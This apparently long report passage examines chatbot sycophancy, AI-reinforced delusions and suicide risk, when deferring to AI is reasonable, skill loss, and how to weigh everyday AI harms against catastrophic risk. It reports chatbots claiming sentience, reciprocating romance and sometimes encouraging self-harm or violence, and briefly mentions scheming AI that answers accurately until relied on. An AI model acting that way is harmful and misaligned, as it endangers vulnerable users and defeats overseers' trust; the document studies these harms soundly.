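The same calculation gives 48,000 conversations a day in which someone seems to have adopted a false belief. Both figures assume that the chatbot behaves as Claude did in December 2025 and that people talk to it about the same things. A chatbot that people use less for programming and more for companionship would probably have a higher rate. The figures are also for conversations rather than people, so one person in a delusional spiral might be counted several times in a day.

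These estimates also depend on how accurately Claude Opus 4.5 rated the conversations. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so a moderate case rated severe still counts as agreement. Because severe cases are rare, even a low error rate could greatly inflate the count. If the model wrongly rated just one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors would account for about 50,000 of the 76,000. There is no evidence that it made this many mistakes, but the agreement figure does not rule it out. The initial filter lowers the count, because it missed about a tenth of the conversations rated moderate or severe. Tens of thousands of conversations a day is a reasonable rough estimate of how often people have this kind of exchange, but there is no comparable estimate of how many people are harmed.

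### Psychosis, suicide and emotional reliance

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week 0.07% of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at about that time, so this comes to roughly 560,000 people in the first group and 1.2 million in each of the others. Some people belong to more than one group, so adding the numbers together would overstate the total.

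OpenAI calls these figures initial estimates and warns that its system produces false alarms. The company compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

The figures are not evidence that ChatGPT made anyone ill. Among 800 million people, many will be psychotic or suicidal in any week, and some of them will tell a chatbot about it. To find out whether ChatGPT makes more people ill, researchers would have to compare its users with similar people who don't use it. Ibrahim and colleagues cite surveys that link frequent personal conversations with AI to anxiety and depression, but these have the same problem, because unhappy people may be more likely to seek such conversations.

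OpenAI's figures show that a great many people talk to ChatGPT when a careless reply could do serious damage. On mental health conversations that OpenAI chose for their difficulty, its automated grader found that the August 2025 version of GPT-5 behaved as the company wanted 27% of the time, compared with 92% for an October update. Clinicians found 39% fewer undesirable replies from the update than from GPT-4o, though they agreed with one another only 71 to 77% of the time across the three areas they reviewed. Because the test used hard cases, the 27% does not mean that the August version mishandled most mental health conversations in general, but it suggests that vulnerable people were using a product with serious faults that the company could have corrected sooner.

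### What the evidence on delusions can support

The most detailed study of these delusions is *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, in which Jared Moore and colleagues examined 391,562 messages from 19 users' conversations with chatbots. The users or their families had reported that a chatbot harmed the user psychologically. Some users had come to believe that they had discovered faster-than-light travel or made a chatbot conscious. One died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

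In 18 of the 19 logs, the chatbot claimed to have feelings or otherwise presented itself as sentient. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was about seven times as likely to express it in return within the next three messages. Conversations went on for more than twice as long after a romantic message from either side, although this could be because infatuated people talk for longer.

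The researchers found 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56% of them, but encouraged or assisted it in about 10%. Users expressed violent thoughts in 82 messages, and the paper gives two different figures for how often the chatbot encouraged them, a third and a sixth.

More than 70% of the chatbots' messages contained sycophancy as the researchers defined it. Their definition includes summarising what the user has just said, which good listeners also do and which accounted for 36% of messages. The figures for encouraging violence or self-harm are more worrying because they do not depend on such a broad definition.

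These logs cover 19 cases that the researchers selected because they had gone badly, many of them through a support group. They can't be used to estimate how common such cases are, and there was no comparison group of people who talked to a chatbot just as much and stayed well. Moore was cautious too, telling Dupré (2026), in *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns*, that chatbots "seem to encourage, or at least play a role in" these spirals.

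Clinical evidence is still sparse. The study of the chat logs cites a report by Pierre and colleagues on a single case and a review of psychiatrists' case notes by Olsen and colleagues, who identified 38 patients whose mental health a chatbot may have harmed. Case notes depend on what a psychiatrist happened to ask about and write down, and they can't show whether a patient would have become ill anyway.

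People with psychosis have long built new technology into their delusions. A classic paper from 1919 describes a patient who believed that a machine with invisible wires was influencing them. Similarly, a chatbot may sometimes supply the subject of a delusion without causing it. But a chatbot also replies to the user, and this difference is important because some psychological models of psychosis suggest that an odd idea is more likely to become a delusion if other people endorse it instead of testing it against reality. The chatbots in these logs repeatedly endorsed such ideas.

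There is good evidence that chatbots have reinforced delusions in some people, and families have taken several such cases to court. The evidence that chatbots cause delusions in people who would otherwise have stayed well is much weaker. Researchers have not settled on a name for the condition. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) asks whether "AI psychosis" should be a separate clinical entity, while Moore and his colleagues prefer "AI delusions", which names a symptom rather than a diagnosis.

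### Benefits to set against the harm

Chatbots also help some people with the same kinds of problem. Moore and his colleagues cite a randomised trial in which American adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders used a therapy chatbot built on generative AI. Their symptoms improved significantly more than those of people on a waiting list. A waiting list is an easy comparison to beat, and a chatbot made for therapy may behave very differently from a general one. Still, many people who confide in a chatbot have no therapist, so the comparison may be fair for them.

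Chatbots can also correct false beliefs. In a 2024 article in *Science*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported that conversations with an AI durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* found that a default chatbot made people's choices more accurate on average, even though its language was sycophantic. A chatbot can therefore give most users a more accurate view of the world while leaving a few much worse off. Neither an average nor a collection of 19 disastrous cases would show both effects.

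### How far the results apply to current models

None of these studies tested the models that most people use in December 2026. Cheng and colleagues finished testing in August 2025, and their newest model was GPT-5. Ibrahim and colleagues ran their experiments in early 2026 but used a version of GPT-4o from November 2024.

Newer models are not necessarily less sycophantic. When every reply in the *Science* data is counted, OpenAI's GPT-5 explicitly endorsed users' actions in 39% of its answers to ordinary advice requests, compared with 19% for the older GPT-4o. When the actions were potentially harmful, GPT-5 endorsed them in 4% of its answers, compared with 15% for GPT-4o. However, GPT-4o graded the replies, and some may have been easier for it to classify than others.

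Anthropic reports less sycophancy in its newer models but says it has not eliminated the problem. According to Ibrahim and colleagues, a 2026 analysis of conversations with Claude found that sycophancy was most common in relationship advice.

Companies have a strong reason to deal with the most dangerous conversations first. A later OpenAI update on risks that emerge gradually over a conversation focuses on self-harm and harm to others. It would not cover a user who wants to be told she was right to stop speaking to her brother.

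## When relying on an AI is reasonable and when it weakens judgement

A flattering chatbot is a poor source of advice about a quarrel, but the same person might do well to trust it about a rash or a tax form. If a source is right more often than you are, following it will usually make you right more often. This is the most serious objection to worrying about deference, because it implies that people who insist on thinking for themselves will often do worse. Philosophers debated it before chatbots existed, mostly with doctors and other human experts in mind.

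### Should an expert's view replace your own?

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski gave one answer in a 2012 book. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Epistemic Authority* explains that she modelled her account on Joseph Raz's theory of political authority. Her preemption thesis holds that an authority's belief gives a person a reason that replaces her own reasons and "is not simply added to them". Suppose a patient thinks a mole is harmless because it has looked the same for years, but a dermatologist tells her it is dangerous. On Zagzebski's view, the patient should stop counting the mole's appearance as a reason. If the dermatologist had called it harmless, the patient would have had the same reason to believe that. The dermatologist has this authority because the patient has conscientiously judged that she is more likely to form beliefs that survive her own reflection if she believes the dermatologist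 than if she works it out herself.

The main support for this view is the track-record argument, which *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) traces to Raz and Zagzebski. If the dermatologist is right nine times in ten and the patient six times in ten, letting the patient's opinion change the conclusion will, on average, replace a better judgement with a worse one. Even a compromise between the two would be less accurate than the dermatologist's judgement alone.

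The rival "total evidence" view treats the expert's belief as strong evidence that a person should weigh with everything else she knows. Jäger (2016), in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding*, objects that preemption gives poor results when the person and the authority already agree. For example, suppose a woman is right about 70% of yes-or-no questions, an AI is right about 85%, and their mistakes are unrelated. Both will be right 59.5% of the time and both wrong 4.5% of the time, so when they agree, they have a 59.5/64, or about 93%, chance of being right. If she discards her own reasons, she will be only 85% sure when she has grounds to be 93% sure.

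When she and the AI disagree, the AI is right 71% of the time, so both views, including the one that counts her own opinion, recommend the AI's answer. The views differ when she has special reason to trust herself. Suppose she is 95% sure about one question and is usually right when she feels that sure. The AI's disagreement should then lower her confidence to 77%, so she should keep her own answer, but under a strict reading of preemption she would have to give it up.

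Jennifer Lackey argues in *To preempt or not to preempt* that neither always adding an authority's reasons to one's own nor always replacing one's own with the authority's is a sound policy. The arithmetic fits her conclusion, since a person with no relevant knowledge loses nothing by deferring completely, while someone with a little knowledge gains from using it only if she can tell when it is reliable.

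### Can an AI be an authority?

Lange thinks some AI systems can be authorities in this sense even if they don't have beliefs, because what matters is how reliable they are in their field. But he argues against preemption, which means letting their answers replace people's own reasons, because he thinks three familiar objections to it are stronger for AI than for human experts.

One problem with deferring to an AI is that it may have missed relevant reasons. A user who knows that an AI usually outperforms doctors may assume that it has already considered everything she knows, even though it may have no information about her pregnancy. Another problem is that people can grow up trusting the wrong authorities and find it hard to reconsider. Lange thinks AI makes this worse because it shows no hesitation or self-doubt that might alert them. He also worries that a doctor who defers to an unexplained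 verdict gives up her own reasons without getting new ones.

That last objection applies less to chatbots than to the image-reading systems Lange often has in mind, because a chatbot will explain its answer at length. But the explanation may not reflect how the model reached the answer.

Lange's alternative is that people should defer to a proven AI by default but hold back, or reconsider, in any of these circumstances:

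- **Domain mismatch.** The question lies outside the field in which the AI has proved itself, as when a system tested on adults' X-rays reads a child's.
- **Doubts about reliability.** Evidence has emerged of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- **Conflicting authority.** A comparably reliable person or AI disagrees.
- **New evidence.** The user has a reason that the AI plausibly did not consider, such as a recent trip abroad.

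Lange describes an AI's answer as one reason among others, yet under this rule people either defer or hold back. When none of the four conditions applies, they should do much the same as Zagzebski would recommend, except that in practice they have to keep their own reasons in mind to notice when a condition does apply. Lange comes closer to real weighing in a later paper, *Calibrated Epistemic Deference to Conversational AI in Mental Healthcare*. He accepts that patients should not trust a chatbot as they would a therapist, but argues that they can still rationally give its statements weight in proportion to its demonstrated reliability.

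He thinks few current AI systems meet his standard for authority, which requires sustained accuracy in a field, continuing checks and some way for users to notice when they should hold back. Narrow medical imaging systems that have gone through rigorous clinical trials come close.

Sycophancy is another problem for the track-record argument, which assumes that an adviser's answer does not depend on what the user hopes to hear. A chatbot might be right 85% of the time on neutral questions but much less often when the user has hinted at a wrong answer. This also complicates Lange's sensible suggestion that users tell the AI what it may have missed. Telling a chatbot "I came back from Kenya last week" gives it useful evidence, but adding "I'm sure it's malaria" may lead it to agree even if the user is wrong.

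### When checking helps and when it hurts

Most people who check an AI's answers will catch some of its mistakes and introduce others. Suppose the woman and the AI each face 1,000 questions. She gets 700 right on her own, and the AI gets 850 right. If she always defers, she also gets 850. If she overrides the AI whenever she disagrees with it, she is back at 700. But suppose she can tell which answers look suspicious, so that she corrects a third of the AI's 150 mistakes and wrongly overrides only 3% of its 850 right answers:

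850 + 50 − 25.5 = 874.5

She now scores about 87%, better than she or the AI could do alone. Whether the same habits help her depends on how good the AI is.

| AI's accuracy | Her score if she always defers | Her score if she checks |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 72% |
| 85% | 85% | 87% |
| 95% | 95% | 94% |

When the AI's accuracy is above about 92%, her checking does more harm than good, because the AI makes so few mistakes that her wrong corrections outnumber the right ones. A person with a very accurate adviser therefore has reason to stop second-guessing it, and advice to "always check" can be bad unless the person checks well.

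The 60% row shows the danger in doing so. An AI that is right 85% of the time on familiar cases may fall to 60% on unfamiliar ones. If the woman has kept her skill, and it works as well on these cases, she can still reach 70% alone or 72% by checking the AI's answers. If she has lost it, her accuracy falls to the AI's 60%. She may not notice the drop, because the answers will look the same as before.

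These numbers are invented, but they show which facts matter. Deference is reasonable when the AI is more accurate than the person and she has no good way to spot its mistakes. It becomes harmful if it destroys a skill she will need when the AI fails. As AI improves, she gains less each day from keeping that skill, and the same shrinking benefit causes shared knowledge to collapse in the model by Acemoglu and colleagues.

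### Measuring appropriate reliance

Experiments on reliance have long used a "judge" who receives advice and decides what to do with it. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) explain in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* that counting how often people end up with the AI's answer is misleading, because they may have agreed with it already. Some researchers therefore ask people for an answer before and after the advice and count how often they switch. For numerical estimates, they can calculate the "weight of advice". Someone who values a house at £200,000, hears £300,000 from an AI and settles on £250,000 has moved halfway to the AI's figure, so the weight is 0.5.

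None of these measures shows whether people were wise to move toward the AI's answer. To judge that, researchers need to know how often people follow the AI when it is right and how often they keep their own view when the AI is wrong. The woman who checks answers follows the AI on 97% of its right answers but keeps her own view on only 33% of its wrong ones, a difference that a single combined score would hide.

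Ibrahim and colleagues note that overreliance is commonly defined as accepting a wrong answer, or delegating a task one should not have delegated. The first part of that definition depends on the result, so someone who always follows an AI that is 99% accurate would "overrely" once in every hundred questions, even if she had no way to do better. A company that tried only to reduce this count could do so by making people distrust good advice. Underreliance can also do harm, and people who have seen an algorithm make a mistake sometimes ignore its accurate recommendations afterwards.

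Like sycophancy, overreliance is harder to measure when people ask about life choices or ethics, where Ibrahim and colleagues think uncritical agreement may matter more. The track-record argument is also weaker for such questions, because nobody can compile a track record on whether to leave a marriage. A chatbot can still help with the factual parts of such a decision, such as what a divorce would cost.

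### Diagnosis and voting

An AI's usefulness also depends on what people would otherwise rely on, as two recent tests illustrate. In October 2026, *Science* published a study of Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), the system worked through 304 simulated versions of complex cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine*. It could ask for more information, order tests and revise its diagnosis as results arrived.

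| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians with textbooks and online references | Physicians without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 304 complex cases | 83% | 36% | 22% |

On a separate set of more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO was right 80% of the time and physicians 47%.

Microsoft reported similar results for an earlier version in 2025, when the system scored 85.5% and 21 physicians scored 20%. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, objected that the test had denied the physicians textbooks, colleagues and other ordinary resources. In the new study, which partly addresses this objection, references raised the physicians' score by 14 percentage points but closed less than a quarter of the gap. The physicians still worked alone, so a hospital team might have done better, and simulated cases cannot show whether patients would recover faster. Microsoft plans a study with real patients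 at a hospital in Boston.

Even with those limits, the result is strong evidence that a lone generalist with a baffling case should take such a system's suggestion very seriously, but it does not show that she should accept it without thinking. A difficult case in a journal reaches the system as an orderly file, while a real patient may forget to mention a symptom or describe it badly. The doctor may also see something that never enters the file, which is Lange's "new evidence" condition.

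For the voting test, researchers working for a nonprofit, Innovating for the Public Good, put common voter questions to seven AI services in the weeks before the US midterm elections. The test produced 151,872 answers across 63 contested races, according to Gardner (2026) in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*. In October, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of a report by the broadcaster NPR. In 5.9% of answers, the error could mislead a voter, for instance into missing a deadline.

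Accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question. On voting questions, Claude gave wrong or outdated information one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. Claude once gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

MAI-DxO was wrong about 17% of the complex medical cases, slightly more than the chatbots' 14% error rate on voting logistics. Yet relying on the AI is much easier to defend in the medical case, because the doctor's alternative is worse. Her own judgement is right about a third of the time on such cases. A voter can look up the deadline in a few minutes on the election office's website, which is free and nearly always correct, so relying on a chatbot for it makes very little sense.

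Voting rules are also a difficult subject for a language model, partly because they change much faster than diseases do. States United's *AI and Elections* points out that deadlines and polling places differ between states, counties and precincts and change with every election. Even if a model was trained on a great deal of text about American elections, most of that text may be about the wrong year or county.

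Other tests have produced different error rates because their questions differed. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% of election answers from four chatbots contained a factual error. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) describes more than 3,000 guides that six chatbots wrote for addresses across the United States. In 48% of cases, the chatbots did not say which congressional district the address was in, and ChatGPT listed a Missouri Senate race that was not taking place. Many of the mistakes came from websites that seemed to be partly AI-written.

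Chatbots did better at rejecting propaganda. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes an experiment with the ratings company NewsGuard in which chatbots mostly pushed back against false stories spread by foreign states, and did better than ordinary search results. The AI summaries above search results did worse than the links. Someone who would otherwise have clicked on the first few links was therefore better off asking a chatbot about such a story, but should not rely on one for poll closing times.

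Few users can be expected to know all this. Ibrahim and colleagues cite research suggesting that people struggle to predict how a language model will do in one field from its successes and failures in another. Someone who has seen a chatbot explain a blood test correctly has some reason to think it will get a registration deadline right, since that looks like an easier question. Advice to rely on AI only as much as its accuracy warrants is hard to follow without a published error rate for the kind of question being asked.

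### Does using AI weaken people's skills?

The case for checking an AI's answers assumes that people stay able to check them. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, a paper led by Grace Liu of Carnegie Mellon University, reports three randomised experiments that tested this with 1,222 people in the United States. Participants worked through problems on fractions or reading comprehension. Half or slightly more of them had GPT-5 in a sidebar. It already had each problem and, for the fractions, the solution, so participants could get an answer just by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone the same three final problems. Participants could skip any problem, and nobody lost money for skipping or for a wrong answer.

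| Experiment | People analysed | Solved without AI (earlier AI use / none) | Skipped (earlier AI use / none) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The researchers acknowledge that the first experiment screened people in a flawed way. They excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but people with the AI could solve three without being able to do fractions. Exclusions removed 43 people from the group without AI and only six from the group with it, which probably left the group without AI better at fractions. In the second experiment, they screened people with a short test before anyone used AI. The gap in correct answers shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, and the difference in how often people skipped problems was small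 enough to be chance. The 6-point gap is the better estimate for fractions.

In the second experiment, people who asked the AI for hints did better on the final problems than people who asked for answers, but how they used the AI may not be the reason. The 61% who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the 77% for people who had no AI. However, participants chose for themselves how to use the AI, and those who had it but ignored it solved 89%. Ignoring the AI cannot have improved their fractions, so they were probably more able or more motivated from the start, in ways that three easy test questions did not detect. The same could be true of the people who asked for hints.

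The experiments show that ten or fifteen minutes with an AI can make people do worse immediately afterwards. They are weaker evidence that anyone lost a skill. The group without AI had just practised on a dozen problems while many of the others had not, which may explain part of the gap. Some people may also have been annoyed to lose a helpful tool halfway through a task that paid the same whatever they did. Nobody tested the participants again the next day.

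### Schools and hospitals

In a trial published in *PNAS* in 2025, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues had nearly a thousand Turkish high school students practise mathematics with their usual materials, a plain GPT-4 chatbot, or a tutoring version that offered hints and drew on teachers' guidance. The plain chatbot raised scores during practice by 48% and the tutor by 127%. In an exam without AI, students who had used the tutor scored about the same as those who had practised without AI, while students who had used the plain chatbot scored 17% lower.

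This trial is stronger evidence than the online experiments because the students were learning real schoolwork and had a reason to care about the exam. It shows that success with an AI can be a misleading sign of learning. The tutoring version removed the harm, but although students did much better with it during practice, they showed no clear benefit in the exam. A separate randomised study by André Barcaui, cited by Liu and her colleagues, found lasting losses among undergraduates who had used ChatGPT for coursework.

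Relying on AI may keep students from acquiring a skill, and it may also cause experts to lose skills they already have. The best-known evidence that it might affect experts this way comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for growths that could turn into cancer. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied examinations done without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced an AI that highlights possible growths on the screen. Doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of patients before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards.

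A fall of that size would matter to patients, because a missed growth may become a cancer. But the study, published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025, was observational, and the patients or the workload may have changed between the two periods. Patients as a whole could also be better off despite the doctors' decline if the AI finds enough additional growths when it is switched on. The result justifies a randomised study in which some experienced doctors use AI for months, others do not, and all are then tested without it.

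Michael Gerlich's 2025 survey of 666 people in the UK, published in *Societies*, found that those who used AI tools more scored lower on critical thinking and reported more cognitive offloading. The survey is often cited as evidence that AI damages critical thinking in general, but a survey taken at one time cannot show which came first. People who dislike hard thinking may use AI more often, in which case they would score low without it too. Age could also explain part of the link, because younger participants relied more on AI and scored lower. Gerlich's statistical model treats offloading as the step between AI use and weaker thinking, but that order is an assumption, and the data would look much the same if the influence ran the other way.

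### Calculators, satnavs and tutors

People made similar complaints about earlier tools, and most of us don't regret losing the ability to do long division quickly. In *AI as Part of Self*, Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026) argue that aids such as writing and calculation generally reorganised people's mental work without weakening it overall. They think AI is different because it can also take over judgement. The danger they see is "unstructured delegation", where people hand over evaluation without being given a new role. Their paper is a position paper and reports no new experiment.

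The comparison with satnavs is only partly reassuring. A driver who relies on one may know a city less well, but she finds out when it takes her to the wrong place, and a paper map will usually get her home. A person who relies on a chatbot to judge an argument may never find out that it judged badly. The calculator comparison also has a limit, as Liu and her colleagues point out. Adults can leave fractions to a machine, but children who never understand them will struggle with algebra. So it is reasonable to leave a skill to a machine if people don't need that skill to learn something else or to notice when the machine is wrong.

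Professions could deliberately protect the second kind of skill. If the woman in the earlier example answers one question in ten on her own to stay in practice, her overall score falls from about 87% to just under 86%, still slightly better than always deferring. A doctor who did the same, though, would give every tenth patient a less reliable diagnosis. If she instead wrote down her own diagnosis before looking at the AI's, she would get practice on every case without losing accuracy, though it would take more time. Lange expects his account to keep skills from wasting away because people would have to stay alert for reasons not to defer. That seems optimistic, because doctors who defer almost every time get little practice at anything else unless someone builds it into their work.

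Better design can help, as the tutoring chatbot shows, but students can usually open another chatbot that gives the answer. Liu and her colleagues call tutoring modes and limits on use "band-aids" for this reason. They want developers to train AI systems to support people's long-term ability, as a good mentor would, but they admit they have not tested whether such a system would keep the benefits of AI help.

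AI can also improve people's judgement directly. In the study by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, conversations with an AI lowered belief in conspiracy theories by about 20% on average, for at least two months. The AI responded to the specific evidence each person had offered. If the facts persuaded them, people were not simply deferring to the AI, because they came away with reasons they could repeat and check. But an equally skilled chatbot could argue for a falsehood, and people who cannot check its facts would have trouble telling whether it was right.

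### Deferring to a superintelligence

The track-record argument is strongest when the AI is far more capable than any person. The EA Forum's *Principle of epistemic deference* summarises the conclusion Bostrom drew from this in *Superintelligence*, that humanity should defer to a superintelligence's beliefs whenever feasible because they are more likely to be true than ours. The earlier arithmetic supports him, since human corrections do more harm than good once an adviser is accurate enough.

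However, Bostrom's principle concerns what a superintelligence believes, and people would have access only to what it told them. Years of accurate answers would not prove that it was honest, because one of Cotra's Schemers would also answer accurately until people depended on it. To follow the principle safely, people would need an independent way to test the system's honesty, and enough of them would still need the skill to carry out the test.

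## How to weigh a common harm against a possible catastrophe

A funder with money for one project may have to choose between making chatbots less flattering and testing whether a very capable AI is honest. Work on flattery would reduce harms that already reach a great many people, though most are small. The honesty test might be useless, or it might help prevent a disaster from which nobody could recover.

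People who compare such projects usually start from expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A project with a one in ten chance of saving 1,000 lives has an expected value of 100 lives, the same as a project that is certain to save 100. Some people think a sensible person should also give weight to the first project's nine in ten chance of saving nobody.

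### What an extra dollar achieves

The biggest problem is not always the best place for the next dollar. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, from a charity that advises people on careers, divides the question into three parts:

- **Scale.** How much better would the world be if people solved the problem?
- **Solvability**, often called tractability. How much of the problem would doubling the effort solve?
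- **Neglectedness.** How much effort is already going into it?

The EA Forum's *ITN framework* credits the informal version to Holden Karnofsky, around 2013, and the formula to Owen Cotton-Barratt, in late 2014:

good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

Suppose that solving a problem completely would save 100,000 lives, so solving 1% of it would save 1,000. Suppose also that each 1% increase in funding solves 0.1% of the problem, and that the field spends $50 million a year. An extra $1 million is then a 2% increase, which solves 0.2% of the problem and saves 200 lives. If the field already spent $500 million a year and the other assumptions stayed the same, the extra $1 million would save 20.

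Neglect is a reason to prioritise a problem because people tend to take the best opportunities first. But they don't always. For example, a safety test that is useful only once every leading laboratory has adopted it may do most of its good late, when many people already work in the field.

How people define a problem can also bias the comparison. 80,000 Hours warns that carefully chosen narrow problems tend to look better than broad ones. "Stop chatbots encouraging suicide" will probably rank above "prevent loss of control", and "secure the computers that train the largest models" will probably rank above "protect human judgement", whichever cause deserves more money overall.

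### A comparison in which every figure is an assumption

Imagine two programmes that cost $100 million each. One tries to prevent AI from causing human extinction, and the other tries to prevent serious harm to chatbot users over one year, such as a psychotic episode or the loss of a marriage. The table lists the comparison's assumptions and how to check them.

| Assumption | Figure | How to check it |
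|---|---|---|
| People who would die in an extinction | 8 billion | Population counts |
| Cut in the chance of extinction, hopeful estimate | 0.001 percentage points | No known way |
| Cut in the chance of extinction, cautious estimate | A thousandth of that | No known way |
| Chatbot users | 1.2 billion | Company records |
| Users who would come to serious harm in the year | 1 in 10,000 | A large study with a comparison group |
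| Share of those harms the programme prevents | 1 in 10 | A trial of the programme |
| How bad one such harm is | A twentieth as bad as a death | A value judgement |

The hopeful estimate gives

8,000,000,000 × 0.00001 = 80,000 expected lives saved

and the cautious estimate gives 80. For the chatbot programme,

1,200,000,000 × 1/10,000 × 1/10 = 12,000 serious harms prevented

which, at a twentieth of a death each, is worth 600 lives. The extinction programme therefore does over a hundred times as much good as the chatbot programme on the hopeful estimate, and less than a seventh as much on the cautious one. They come out equal if the extinction programme lowers the risk by about one in 13 million.

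The chatbot figure is also uncertain. If one user in a million came to serious harm, the programme would be worth 6 lives. If one in a thousand did, and each harm were half as bad as a death, it would be worth 60,000. But a large enough study could reduce the uncertainty about the harm rate, and people could openly debate how bad a ruined marriage is. No study could measure the change in extinction risk. To detect a fall from 10% to 9.999% by counting outcomes, researchers would need more than ten billion Earths with the programme and as many without it.

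A safety programme could also raise the risk of catastrophe instead of lowering it. Human feedback training began partly as safety research and helped make chatbots good enough to sell, which may have sped up the development of more dangerous systems. A programme that raised the risk by the same tiny amount would cause 80,000 expected deaths.

### Where a figure like 0.001 points comes from

Nobody can observe such a change, so people estimate it from guesses about separate steps. Someone might put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%, the figure Christiano gave for a takeover within a year. They might then guess that a certain safety technique has a one in ten chance of preventing it, that their money has a one in 100 chance of making the difference to whether anyone develops the technique in time, and that the companies have a one in ten chance of using it. Multiplied together, these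 come to one in 100,000, or 0.001 percentage points.

Multiplying four guesses is better than picking a single number, since people can dispute each guess and sometimes find evidence about it, such as how often companies have adopted earlier safety techniques. But the errors also multiply. Someone could easily make each guess six times too high in good faith, and the product would then be about 1,300 times too high, which is more than the gap between the hopeful and cautious estimates.

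It is better to compare whole portfolios of work than to ignore probabilities below some threshold. A threshold would stop people from justifying a project simply by attaching an enormous prize to a minute chance. But if the forecasts are even roughly right, the danger itself is not a minute chance, even though a single programme's effect on it is. A thousand such programmes might together cut the risk by a whole percentage point, yet a funder who applied the threshold to each one separately would reject them all. Any ranking that would reverse if one guess were ten times smaller also deserves distrust.

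### Do people who are not yet born count?

The figure of 80,000 counts only people alive today. Longtermists, who think that improving the far future is among the most important things people can do, would add everyone who might live later. In 2013 Bostrom imagined a billion people living on Earth at any time for another billion years, which comes to about 10 million billion lives. He concluded that cutting existential risk by "one-millionth of one percentage point" was worth at least 100 million lives. By that estimate, no realistic programme on chatbots could do as much good.

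Other philosophers think there is no moral reason to create happy people, because those who are never born do not miss anything. On that view, extinction is terrible for the people who die in it, but the absence of later generations adds nothing to the loss.

This disagreement matters less to the choice than it might seem. If each person alive today has 40 years left on average, the extinction programme costs about $31 per year of life saved on the hopeful estimate and about $31,000 on the cautious one. The chatbot programme costs about $4,200. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2023) gives about $100 as a benchmark for the best global health charities, and notes that many governments value a year of life at tens of thousands of dollars. A government could therefore justify either programme without considering future generations.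 A donor who wanted to do the most good per dollar would fund the extinction programme on the hopeful estimate and malaria nets on the cautious one.

### Thorstad's criticisms of astronomical value

Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that future people count fully, but he still thinks calculations like Bostrom's are too high by many orders of magnitude. He finds three mistakes in them.

Bostrom's calculation treats the risk over a billion years as a single quantity that people today can lower. But humanity would have to survive each of those ten million centuries. To have even a one in 100 million chance of doing so, it would need to keep the risk below two in a million per century, while many longtermists put this century's risk at 15 to 20%. This seemingly tiny improvement would therefore require making every century about 100,000 times safer, and people today have little control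 over the distant ones.

The calculations also tend to ignore background risk, meaning all the other things that could end humanity. A civilisation that escapes one danger may still die of another. If the risk is the same in every century, Thorstad's reasoning gives

expected lives saved = cut in this century's risk × lives per century ÷ risk per century

With ten billion lives per century, a cut of 0.001 percentage points would be worth the following:

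| Risk in each century | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|
| None for the next 500 million years | 500 billion |
| 0.1% | 100 million |
| 1% | 10 million |
| 20% | 500,000 |

At a risk of 20% per century, humanity can expect to last only about five centuries, so there is less future to save. Thorstad calls this a "dialectical flip" because people who want others to worry about extinction often argue that the risks are very high, but a high risk in every century makes surviving this one less valuable.

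His remaining criticism is that longtermists often estimate how many people the Earth or the galaxy could support, whereas demographers study how many children people actually have. Fertility is below replacement level in most rich countries. If fertility worldwide settled at about 1.66 births per woman, one projection is that no more than 20 to 30 billion more people would ever be born. Under the hopeful estimate, they would add 200,000 to 300,000 expected lives to the original 80,000.

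Thorstad tests the combined effect of the corrections by reworking a published estimate for a $250 billion programme against biological catastrophes. In one version of that estimate, the programme cost $18 to $50 per year of life saved. After he allows for a 20% background risk and counts only the risk reduction in this century, the cost rises to between $35,000 and $100,000.

Many people who put loss of control first may answer that this century is unusually dangerous, and that if humanity gets through the arrival of superintelligence safely, the risk will drop and stay low. Thorstad calls this the Time of Perils Hypothesis and says the astronomical case depends on it more than its supporters tend to realise. It is a bold prediction, because although an honest superintelligence might help prevent wars and pandemics, the same technology might also create new dangers.

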